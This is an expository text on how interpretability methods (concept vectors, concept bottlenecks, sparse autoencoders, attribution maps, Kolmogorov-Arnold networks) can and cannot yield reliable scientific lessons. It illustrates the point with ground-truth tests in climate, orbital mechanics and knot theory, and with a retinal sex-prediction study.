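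A concept's vector depends on the pictures used to learn it as well as on the network. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) took one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and learned vectors for 32 concepts from each of two public collections of labelled photographs. The cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged only about 0.08. For "rock" it was −0.02, even though the classifiers behind both vectors recognised rocks well, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.83.

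Two classifiers for the same concept can both work even if their vectors are perpendicular. If the presence of a rock slightly raised 100 different activations, one classifier could use the first 50 and another the remaining 50. But then neither vector could be called the network's concept of a rock. A vector may also include something other than the intended concept. Dogs appear in 12% of the pictures in one collection and 0.5% in the other, and if most of the dogs are standing on grass, a classifier can find dogs partly by detecting grass. This is an ordinary shortcut, except that it comes from the examples used to explain the network rather than the data used to train it.

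Other explanations of the same network changed just as much. The team labelled 123 of its neurons with each collection, and 60 got very different labels. One neuron was labelled as representing pool tables with one collection and horses with the other. The explanation of how the network recognised a hockey arena listed "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with one collection, and "plaything" and "road" with the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues sensibly recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data, but somebody has to label those examples.

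They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the scenes they are meant to explain. An explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to recognise than bathrooms, so it is doubtful that the network recognised bathrooms by first recognising these things. Explanations can also contain too many concepts for people to use. In a study, 125 participants recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in a picture when there were 8 to consider and 57% when there were 32, and most wanted no more than 32.

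### Concept bottlenecks

Instead of searching for concepts in a finished network, researchers can build them in. A concept bottleneck model works in two stages:

input → concept scores → prediction

One network learns to estimate concepts that experts have labelled, such as whether a patient's tremor has increased. A second network predicts the outcome, such as Parkinson's disease, from those estimates alone. If the estimates contain only information about the named concepts, a reader can see what each concept contributes to the prediction.

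In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) show that the scores can contain much more than the concepts. They took pictures of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, and removed every 4 and 5. One network learned to estimate the probability that a digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5, so the right answer was always no. Another network then predicted from these two numbers whether the digit was odd or even. Because the right answers were the same for every picture, the concepts couldn't help with this, and the network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

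It could do this because a probability holds more information than a yes or no. A picture that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher score than one that looks nothing like it, so the scores record roughly where each picture lies among the others. The score for 4 had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the digits vary, and that direction alone can tell odd from even with 86% accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) similarly describes the scores as a projection of the data that keeps some of its structure. People call this leakage, which is different from the leakage of test data into training.

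The effect is stronger when an important concept is missing and both stages train together. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers x, y and z, and the task was to say whether at least two were positive. The bottleneck had scores only for "x is positive" and "y is positive". If these have the same answer, that answer settles the matter, and if they differ, everything depends on z. Half of the positive cases and half of the negative cases are of this undecided kind. A random positive case and a random negative case are therefore both undecided a quarter of the time, and then one can only guess which is which. So the best AUROC that x and y allow is

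1 − (1/4 × 1/2) = 0.875

The model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores contained information about z, predicting whether z was positive with an AUROC of about 0.75.

A reader of this model would think that x and y explain almost everything. Mahinpei and colleagues give a medical example of this mistake, in which someone concludes that tremors and Parkinson's disease occur together in the data because the estimated probability of a tremor predicts Parkinson's very well.

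None of the obvious remedies worked fully. An extra score with no label, meant to absorb the missing concept, did not do so consistently. Making the scores uncorrelated doesn't make them independent. For example, if u is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, u and u² are uncorrelated even though u determines u². Replacing the probabilities with a plain yes or no reduces how much information each score can carry, but a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts still captured a surprising amount about the digits.

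Researchers are still working out how to measure leakage, as in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). Not everyone considers it a fault, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) shows. Whether it is one probably depends on what the model is for. The rise from 0.875 to 0.999 helps someone who only wants good predictions but misleads someone who wants to learn what x and y contribute.

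### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder avoids the need for labels. In symbols, it turns a network's activations **h** into features **a**, and these into a reconstruction **ĥ**:

**a** = σ(W_enc **h** + b_enc)
**ĥ** = W_dec **a** + b_dec

The function σ sets many entries to zero and leaves none negative. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the activations. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make this total as small as possible:

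‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + α × Σ aᵢ

The squared term is the error in rebuilding the activations, and the sum is a penalty for using features, weighted by α. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest features. Either way, training favors accurate descriptions that use few features. The formula doesn't measure whether those features are meaningful, so the method relies on the hope that descriptions with few features will use meaningful ones.

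Two effects show how a short description can differ from a meaningful one. The milder one is feature splitting, in which a feature for "mathematics" may split into "algebra" and "geometry" when more features are available. Chanin and colleagues looked for features that detect a word's first letter in autoencoders for Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. They found one for words that start with "l" and another for words that start with "L". A reader can easily recognise both and put them back together.

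Absorption is worse because it leaves gaps in when a feature is active, and these are hard to notice. One autoencoder had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead. This happens because training penalizes the sum of the feature values. Let **s** be the direction for starting with S and **t** the direction for being the word "short", perpendicular and each of length 1. For this word, the network's activations contain **s** + **t**. Two separate features, each with a value of 1, give a penalty of 2. A single feature along (**s** + **t**)/√2 with a value of √2 rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of only 1.41. So training merges "starts with S" into the feature for "short" and turns off the general feature for that word.

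Chanin and colleagues checked this on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly. Absorption appeared when one feature could occur only with another, as "short" can occur only with "starts with S". They then found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity did not get rid of it.

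Many scientific concepts form this kind of hierarchy. Suppose an autoencoder finds a feature for inflammation in a medical model, but the feature doesn't activate for patients with one disease because that disease has its own feature, which also encodes the inflammation. A researcher could conclude that the disease involves no inflammation, even though the model represents that inflammation.

The features also depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their starting parameters. They matched the features to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction the feature adds. Autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared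 42% of their features. Those trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Unshared features often had clear meanings too. For example, only one autoencoder in a pair had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Anyone who studies a single autoencoder will therefore miss some meaningful features.

For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The average was about 75%. This does not show progress since 2025, because the model was different, the autoencoders were smaller, and the test compared only the directions that features add. Most features came back either almost every time or almost never, which is more informative than the average. Removing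 the stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were also more often about superficial things, such as a particular string of letters.

Individually, the unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. This is the leaf problem in a real network, where each run finds roughly the same space but different axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. A researcher can defend a lesson about such features as a group but not about any one of them, just as a botanist with only w₁ and w₂ could say that leaves vary in two ways but not which two.

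Gerasimov and colleagues also built autoencoders from the stable features of many runs, and these rebuilt the activations nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders. Using only stable features would make a lesson more reliable, but a researcher looking for something new may lose it. Unstable features tend to be rare, active on 0.18% of words and word fragments on average compared with 0.44% for stable features, and an undiscovered regularity may well be rare too. Stability also doesn't establish that a feature is one concept, because a feature that merges "starts with S" into "short" would be stable if every run made the same merge.

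### Checking whether concepts are separate

People who name a feature from the inputs that activate it most can't detect absorption, since "short" would never appear on the list for "starts with S". A better check is to choose new examples by whether they fit the concept, make them as varied as possible, and count how often the feature is correctly active or inactive. On held-out words, no autoencoder feature that Chanin and colleagues tested matched an ordinary linear probe trained with labels. Mahinpei and colleagues test the purity of bottleneck scores by trying to predict every concept from each score. A pure score predicts its own concept with an AUROC near 1, but the AUROC for unrelated concepts is near 0.5. In their experiment with x, y and z, every score predicted the wrong concepts with an AUROC above 0.6.

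A plausible name for a feature is weak evidence that the model learned that concept. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study by Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters. These models had learned nothing, but an automatic method still produced plausible descriptions of the features. Anyone who presents a feature as a discovery should run the same procedure on an untrained model for comparison.

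Another check is to change one concept and see how the output changes. Chanin and colleagues asked the language model for the first letter of "short" and turned off one feature at a time. They measured the effect by the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Turning off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they removed only the part of that feature that points in the "starts with S" direction and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. The "short" feature had therefore been supplying the first letter as well as the word, which filled the hole that held-out examples had revealed.

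Such experiments show what the model uses. If the model detects inflammation partly through the age of the slide, turning off the feature changes the prediction whether the feature represents inflammation or age. Changing the input can distinguish the two. For example, researchers can stain a fresh slide and an old slide of the same tissue and compare the feature's value on each.

The strictest check is to compare the recovered concepts with factors that researchers already know. This check has been hard to pass, even for methods backed by proofs. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a box with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters in between. Only five factors varied: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. A network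 trained with labels could read all five from the camera's pictures, so the pictures contained the information needed to recover them.

Each of the three methods tested uses one of the known ways around the impossibility theorem. The method that uses interventions was given 60,000 pictures, and its average correlation with the true factors was 0.285, compared with 0.891 when a simple simulator without noise replaced the real box. The method that compares several kinds of measurement recovered the colours but not the angles, even though it also received sensor readings that tracked the angles almost perfectly. The method that uses changes over time failed on both the simulated and the real data.

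The interventional method requires the factors to determine the picture exactly, but a real camera adds noise, which could explain why the method failed. Gamella and colleagues can't say whether the other two methods failed because of their assumptions or their training. They point out that only failure is really informative here. A method that can't separate five factors in a box probably won't separate the causes of a disease, but one that succeeds with the box might still fail with the disease.

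### New words for machine concepts

Labelled concepts are easier to check because there are examples with known answers, but people can already name all of them, so there is less to learn from finding them. Concepts found without labels might include new ones, but nobody has held-out examples to test those on, and other concepts may describe the same activations equally well.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining words for unfamiliar concepts. Their example is move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and if a general pattern lay behind it, that pattern still has no name. They argue that a good word is general enough to be useful in many situations and specific enough to be informative. It should also name something just beyond what people understand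 now, as in Schut and colleagues' search for AlphaZero concepts that chess grandmasters could learn.

Hewitt and colleagues also tried a technical version. A language model represents each word as a vector. They added a new word and adjusted only its vector, using examples of better and worse responses, until prompts containing the word produced the responses they wanted. They made words for human ideas about the length and diversity of responses, and those words then worked as instructions. They also made a word, good_M, for what the model itself treats as a good response, to study what the model produces when people use it.

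Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe anything with the words they have, but answer this objection by arguing that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine. Without the word "house", for example, it would be hard to talk about houseboats. A name can also be useful before a description exists. Long before anyone identified vitamin C, a word for whatever in fresh lemons prevents scurvy would have let people ask whether limes contain it. But a person has not learned the concept until she can apply the word without asking the model.

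They also think new words reduce wishful thinking. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron whose activity correlated with whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Calling it "sentiment_M" would remind people that it probably differs from what they mean by sentiment. This good advice would have helped the researcher who called her feature "inflammation".

However, giving a concept a new word doesn't separate it from other concepts. The vector for good_M comes from a set of examples, so other examples might produce a different vector, as happened with the concept vectors for rocks. The vector might also combine correctness, length and politeness, and a single word would make that mixture look like one concept. Because the word works in ordinary sentences, people can at least test for this by asking for a response that is good_M but short, or good_M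 but rude, and checking which qualities the response still has.

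## Tests in which the true answer is known

Gamella and colleagues could tell that three methods had failed because they had built the box and knew which five factors varied in it. Researchers can test the whole process from data to lesson in the same way. They choose a problem whose answer they know or can later prove, train a model on data from it, explain the model, and compare the lesson with the answer.

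A wrong lesson can come from the model or from the explanation. In the greenhouse example, an explanation might credit the thermometer reading because the network uses it, or by mistake when the network uses the temperature instead. The lesson is the same in both cases, so the researchers have to find out separately which input the network uses, for example by changing the two inputs one at a time. They can also run the explanation method on the true formula to see whether it works when the model is perfect.

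Getting the right lesson in such a test shows that the path can work for that kind of problem, but it is weak evidence about problems nobody has solved. People who know the answer can adjust the network and the explanation until the explanation gives that answer. A scientist studying an unfamiliar protein can't do this, because the answer isn't known. Test data are also usually free of flaws such as badly stored blood samples. Finally, these tests only cover answers people can already write down, so they leave out regularities too strange or complicated for that, which may be common in M − H.

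### Planted causes in climate data

Climate scientists often judge an attribution map by whether it highlights a region they expect, such as the tropical Pacific. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) object in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* that this is subjective. A map that highlights a cat's ears looks sensible to a person, but the network may have recognised the cat by something else.

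They therefore invented a climate in which they knew every cause. They generated a million artificial maps of monthly sea temperature, each with 458 grid cells, and made the cells vary together as they do in real observations. A value of 0 means that a cell has its normal temperature for the time of year. A formula then turned each map into one number, standing for the climate of some region:

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

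Each C is a randomly chosen function made of straight pieces that equals 0 at the cell's normal temperature. The true contribution of cell i is therefore Cᵢ(xᵢ). If a sea had only three cells, contributing 2, −1 and 0.5, the output would be 1.5 and a perfect attribution map would show those three numbers.

The team trained a network on 900,000 of the million maps and kept the rest for testing. They needed so many because the planted contributions are a fair standard only if the network reproduces F almost exactly. Real observations could not supply that many, since a million monthly maps would cover more than 83,000 years.

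The plain gradient's maps had practically no correlation with the true contributions, because a gradient measures the effect of a little more warming rather than the effect of the warming so far. If a cell adds 3 to the output for the first degree of warming and nothing for any further warming, then at two degrees above normal its contribution is 3 but its gradient is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the temperature would still give 0 for this cell, but over whole maps it matched the true contributions at least as well as any other method the team tried. Two other methods failed because they didn't show whether a cell raised or lowered the output.

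The test favors some methods because its formula, F, adds up a separate contribution from each cell. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, so they must give each cell exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) if the network equals F, the baseline is a map of zeros, and the calculation is exact. In the real climate, the effect of a warm Pacific may depend on the temperature of the Atlantic. If the output were x₁ × x₂ and both cells were at 2, the formula would not determine how much of the resulting 4 belongs to each cell. Mamalakis and colleagues accept that a formula without such interactions may not represent more complex physical problems.

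Some of the same researchers extended the benchmark in 2025 to test the effects of less data and more strongly correlated cells. They trained 360 networks, ten for each combination of nine strengths of correlation and four training set sizes, from a thousand maps to a million. With a million maps, the attributions came close to the planted truth however strong the correlation was. With fewer maps, stronger correlation left the average match about as good, but some attributions fitted well and others badly. Measures of faithfulness hardly changed, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions and that the explanations described them fairly well. Adding up the scores in two-by-two blocks of cells brought the attributions much closer to the truth, because the networks differed mostly in how they divided credit among neighbouring cells.

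LIME's explanations had almost no agreement with the truth in the extended benchmark, so the researchers left LIME out of their analysis. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) had tested LIME on pictures made so that the importance of every pixel was known, and LIME came very close to the truth when the researchers forced it to be robust and faithful. If a method's success doesn't carry over from one artificial problem to another, it may well not carry over to a real one.

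The 2025 extension also found that the more the networks' attributions agreed with each other, the closer they were to the truth. This would be useful if it held for real data, where scientists can measure only the agreement. *How AI Is Changing Climate Science*, from the University of Virginia School of Data Science, describes a later study led by Mamalakis of winter rain and snow in the United States. Nearly all of the study's models relied mainly on the tropical Pacific, and they agreed most in strong El Niño and La Niña years. Mamalakis calls such consistency a good indicator that models "have learned something physical".

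The lesson about the Pacific is very believable, but mainly because decades of other research support it. In the artificial sea, more data brought every network closer to the true formula, so the networks agreed more as they became more accurate. If real measurements contain a confounder, more data could instead bring every network closer to a formula distorted by it.

### Planetary orbits

In the early 1600s, Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits well has found anything like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where the sun and planets would be next. It had 109 million parameters, and its R² was above 0.9999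 on solar systems it had not seen. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.)

Their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, was to train the network a little further on small new tasks (fine-tuning) and watch how it generalised from the few examples it got. Unlike the probes described earlier, this one doesn't examine activations. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next, so a network that had organised its knowledge around these quantities should treat two orbits alike when the quantities are alike. Across 100 artificial tasks, this network often made different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state, and similar ones for orbits in very different states.

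They then tested the force itself. For masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r, Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, and three of them did not contain the distance at all. One was

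F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

The same procedure returned Newton's law for every sample when it was applied to a model given the true masses, positions and velocities instead. The symbolic regression could therefore find the law, and the problem was in the network.

Vafa and colleagues say that the network behaves as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks, which is an example of the gap Oh and Jin describe between accuracy and shared structure. This is a better description than reading these formulas as strange laws that the network was following. The cosine of a cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, so the formula above is not far from a constant, and a search might well return something like it when no simple formula fits.

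The team found something similar with networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When fine-tuned to output the position of every piece, the networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had kept enough information about the board to predict legal moves, but a person who studied them to learn the position would have learned something false.

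### A reply, and what it had to assume

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to choices in how Vafa's team built and trained the transformer. The team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random list of numbers, so neighbouring positions started out no more alike than distant ones. Training only partly fixed this. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the trained numbers, R² was about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, the network can't work out the planet's distance from the sun, which it needs to calculate the force.

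They gave their own transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. These changes were enough for good predictions, but not for the networks to learn Newtonian mechanics. A network given the last 100 positions encoded the ellipse's shape almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less accurately (about 0.9). A network given only the last two positions encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse's shape less accurately (0.9).

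One can see why by writing out the next position. With r for position, a for acceleration and Δt for a short time step,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Without gravity, a planet that moved from 3 to 5 would move on to 7, which is 2 × 5 − 3. If it only reaches 6.8, gravity accounts for the missing 0.2. A network that sees two positions and predicts the third well must calculate something close to gravity's contribution, so it is not very surprising that a probe can find the force in the network. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

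So not all transformers fail in the way Vafa and colleagues found. But the remedy depended on knowing the answer. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because Newton's law needs exactly two, and they found the force by probing for it. They acknowledge that people must know beforehand what to probe for, and that a probe doesn't produce an equation. They also simulated only suns with the same pull. If the suns had different masses, two positions would not be enough to work out how strongly each one attracts its planet.

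The networks with longer memories also made more accurate predictions, since fitting an ellipse to many points evens out the noise. A scientist who knew no physics and picked the most accurate network would have chosen Kepler's description over Newton's. She would have learned correctly that the orbits in these data are ellipses, but nothing about the force. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that calculates the force could handle situations very unlike its training data.

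### Networks made of readable curves

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network is an attempt to make the formula easier to get out. As *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) explains, these networks take their inspiration from a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built up from continuous functions of one variable. For n inputs in a bounded range, with p running from 1 to n and q from 1 to 2n + 1, it can be written

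f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) )

An ordinary network has a single adjustable number on each connection. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network has an adjustable curve there, which people can plot and try to recognise. For example, leaving out the constant G, one can write Newton's law as

F = exp(ln m₁ + ln m₂ − 2 ln r)

so four curves would be enough, three of them logarithms and the last an exponential. A reader who recognised them could write down the law.

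*KAN 2.0* (2024) applies such networks to science, and researchers have used them to recover relations that physicists already knew, such as conserved quantities. A readable network can therefore learn a known law in a form people can use, which Vafa's transformer did not. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the curves will be recognisable, and different curves can give the same function. The product xy, for instance, is also ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², so one training run might produce logarithms and another parabolas. Readers can also recognise a curve only if they already have that function in mind.

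Without such a design, researchers may find very little in a network that they can interpret. *Is the end of Insight in Sight?* (2025) examined a network trained on a problem about thin gases, whose behaviour follows the Boltzmann equation. The network's weights showed little trace of the equation's structure. This is only one example, though, and weights can carry out a calculation without resembling its formula.

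### A theorem about knots

Mathematics allows a different kind of test, because people can prove a lesson they have drawn from an explanation. The best-known example is *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), by Davies, Veličković and colleagues, a team of DeepMind researchers and mathematicians.

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is moved without cutting it. One invariant, the signature σ, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others, such as the volume, come from geometry and exist for hyperbolic knots, where the space around the knot has a natural curved geometry. The team suspected a connection between the algebraic and geometric invariants, so they trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric invariants, and it did far better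 than chance.

An attribution method based on gradients then singled out three of the inputs. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), all three describe the cusp, the region close around the knot, whose boundary is shaped like the surface of a ring. The team trained a second network on these three alone, and it predicted the signature about as well as the first. This shows that the three inputs are nearly sufficient, but other inputs might carry the same information, like the thermometer in the greenhouse. The lectures nonetheless treat the result as decisive evidence that the information about the signature lies almost entirely in the cusp.

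The mathematicians now had three numbers and no formula. The numbers give two steps across the boundary surface, a real number λ for the step along the knot and a complex number μ for the step around it. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

Re means the real part. If λ = 10 and μ = 1 + 2i, then λ/μ = 2 − 4i and the slope is 2. When they plotted the signature against the slope, the points lay close to a straight line. This led to a first conjecture, that some constants c₁ and c₂ satisfy

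|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

for every hyperbolic knot K, where vol is the volume. Several large collections of knots supported it, but it was false. The team built counterexamples from a special family of braids, which ordinary samples had not included.

They repaired it with another invariant that the attribution had ranked fairly high, the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) contains the proof that, for some constant c,

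|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) / inj(K)³

A knot with a radius of 0.1 gets a factor of 1,000, so its signature can lie much further from the line. According to the paper, no previously known work connected the signature with hyperbolic geometry, so this lesson was new as well as true.

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), a review of the work, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that the network played a small role in the knot result and that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough. The near-straight line in the plot supports him, since simple statistics would find that relation once somebody thought of the slope. The mathematicians came up with the slope, the counterexamples and the proof. The attribution shortened the list of quantities they had to think about, a modest contribution that a simpler method might also have made.

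Davis's criticism does not affect the theorem, because the proof does not depend on whether the network was accurate, whether the attribution was faithful, or whether another training run would have ranked the inputs differently. The first conjecture is at least as instructive for other sciences as the theorem. It came from an accurate model and agreed with large samples, so in a field without proofs or deliberate counterexamples it could have gone unrefuted for years.

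### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof explains why a theorem is true, and readers can check it without knowing how anyone found it. If a language model writes one, they don't have to look inside the model or rely on a description of it. But checking can be slow. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents attempts at ten research-level problems, warns that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

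A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, where every step must follow by fixed rules from axioms or earlier results. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which announced results by Astra, a model it had not yet released, on ten long-standing problems. According to the company's statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that marks a step left unproved.

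Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. This leaves readers unsure how often the model succeeds, but failed attempts at other problems don't make a proof any less valid. The omission would matter much more in a study that picked 20 proteins out of 10,000, because some would look important by luck.

Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. If a definition of "hyperbolic knot" accidentally excluded every knot, Lean would accept a proof of any claim about all hyperbolic knots. Most of the lessons in medicine or climate science can't be checked this way, because facts such as how Alzheimer's disease affects the blood can't be proved from axioms.

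## Tests on new data when the truth is unknown

When researchers can't prove a lesson or plant the answer beforehand, they have to test the lesson on observations not used to produce it. For example, an explanation of a model might suggest that people with Alzheimer's disease have less of protein P in their blood. This claim could be wrong in several ways, and no single test rules out all of them.

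### What each test can rule out

Before looking at new data, researchers should write down the claim, its direction and how they will measure it, so that it is harder to adjust the claim later to suit the data. "P is lower in patients" can turn out to be false, but "P behaves differently in patients" fits almost any result, because P could be higher, lower or more variable.

They should then have a laboratory compare the level of P in patients and healthy people, without using the model. The result no longer depends on whether the explanation was faithful. If the attribution method picked the wrong protein, or someone misnamed a feature, the expected difference will probably not appear.

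The measurements should come from data that wasn't used to choose the proteins. Proteins chosen because they differed most between patients and others in one sample will differ in that sample again, even if they have nothing to do with the disease. A new sample rules out this kind of accident, but not a flaw that both samples share, such as patients' tubes being stored longer.

Testing on an independent population, with different clinics, equipment and staff, can expose faults of that kind and also shows whether the lesson generalises. It won't expose a fault shared by every clinic. For example, if patients everywhere take a drug that lowers P, the new data will also show lower P in patients.

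Researchers should also compare P with existing predictors. For example, if P falls with age and the patients are older than the volunteers, P may add nothing once the researchers know everyone's age. This comparison detects rediscoveries and some confounding, but only for factors that somebody measured.

It helps to test the lesson on a condition where it should fail. If low P is specific to Alzheimer's disease, it shouldn't distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people. If it does, P may reflect something more general, such as being ill or taking medication.

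Finally, researchers can intervene, for example by raising P in animals and checking whether the disease slows. This is the most direct way to find out whether low P contributes to the disease or results from it. This test is unnecessary when the lesson is only that two things are associated.

### Correcting for the number of hypotheses

An explanation often suggests many hypotheses at once, and some will pass a test by luck. A p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is really no difference. Researchers commonly accept a hypothesis when p is below 0.05, so about one in 20 false hypotheses will pass. If someone tests 14 false hypotheses that are independent of each other, the chance that at least one passes is

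1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of hypotheses. With 14, each needs a p-value below 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. This keeps the chance of accepting even one false hypothesis below 5%, but it also rejects many true ones.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

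p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × 0.05

It then accepts the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. Suppose five hypotheses have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.5. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the method accepts the first three. Four would pass without a correction, and only one would pass with the Bonferroni correction. If the tests are independent, the method keeps the expected share of false hypotheses among the accepted ones at or below 5%.

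Both corrections work only if researchers count every hypothesis they tried, including those they dropped. Counting is easier with a second sample, because they can test every hypothesis on the first, use the second to retest only those that pass, and correct for the number retested.

### Women's and men's retinas

Ophthalmologists can't tell a person's sex from a photograph of their retina, but neural networks can. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues trained a network on 173,819 photographs. Its AUROC was 0.93 on later photographs from the same British project, and it correctly classified 78.6% of photographs from a London eye hospital. So the photographs contain a regularity that experts hadn't noticed.

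Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out what in a photograph of the eye reveals a person's sex. They chose sex as a test case because nearly every medical dataset records it, although doctors have little need to read it from the eye. They trained a network on about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes. On unseen photographs, its AUROC was 0.66 for a public collection and 0.73 for Vancouver General Hospital. A network they trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

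The team used two kinds of explanation. The first, saliency maps, highlighted mainly the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and to some extent the fovea, the spot with the sharpest vision. For the second, they altered photographs to maximize the network's score for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes, and their optic discs had sharper edges. The team concluded that the vessels and disc might both be more prominent in men, and turned this into 14 hypotheses, each with a predicted direction of difference and a way to measure it.

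The researchers measured the vessels and the disc with outlining software and a separate network that traces vessels, so the results did not depend on the network that predicts sex. They tested all 14 hypotheses on 100 new photographs, then retested nine on another 400 with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The table gives the effect sizes, where d is the difference between the male and female averages divided by the standard deviation.

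| Measure | d in 100 photographs | d in 400 photographs | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| Number of branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| Area of optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.177 |
| Vessel coverage, upper quadrant near the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| Vessel coverage, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.416 |
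| Size of vessel-free zone around fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.416 |
| Vessel coverage, lower quadrant near the temple | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.404 |
| Darkness of ring around optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 |

Five hypotheses held up on the new data, but every effect shrank, and the average fell from 0.69 to about 0.15. Such shrinkage is expected, because only large differences pass in a sample of 100, and many of those are large partly by luck. A team that had stopped after that sample would have reported several differences that don't exist and greatly exaggerated the rest.

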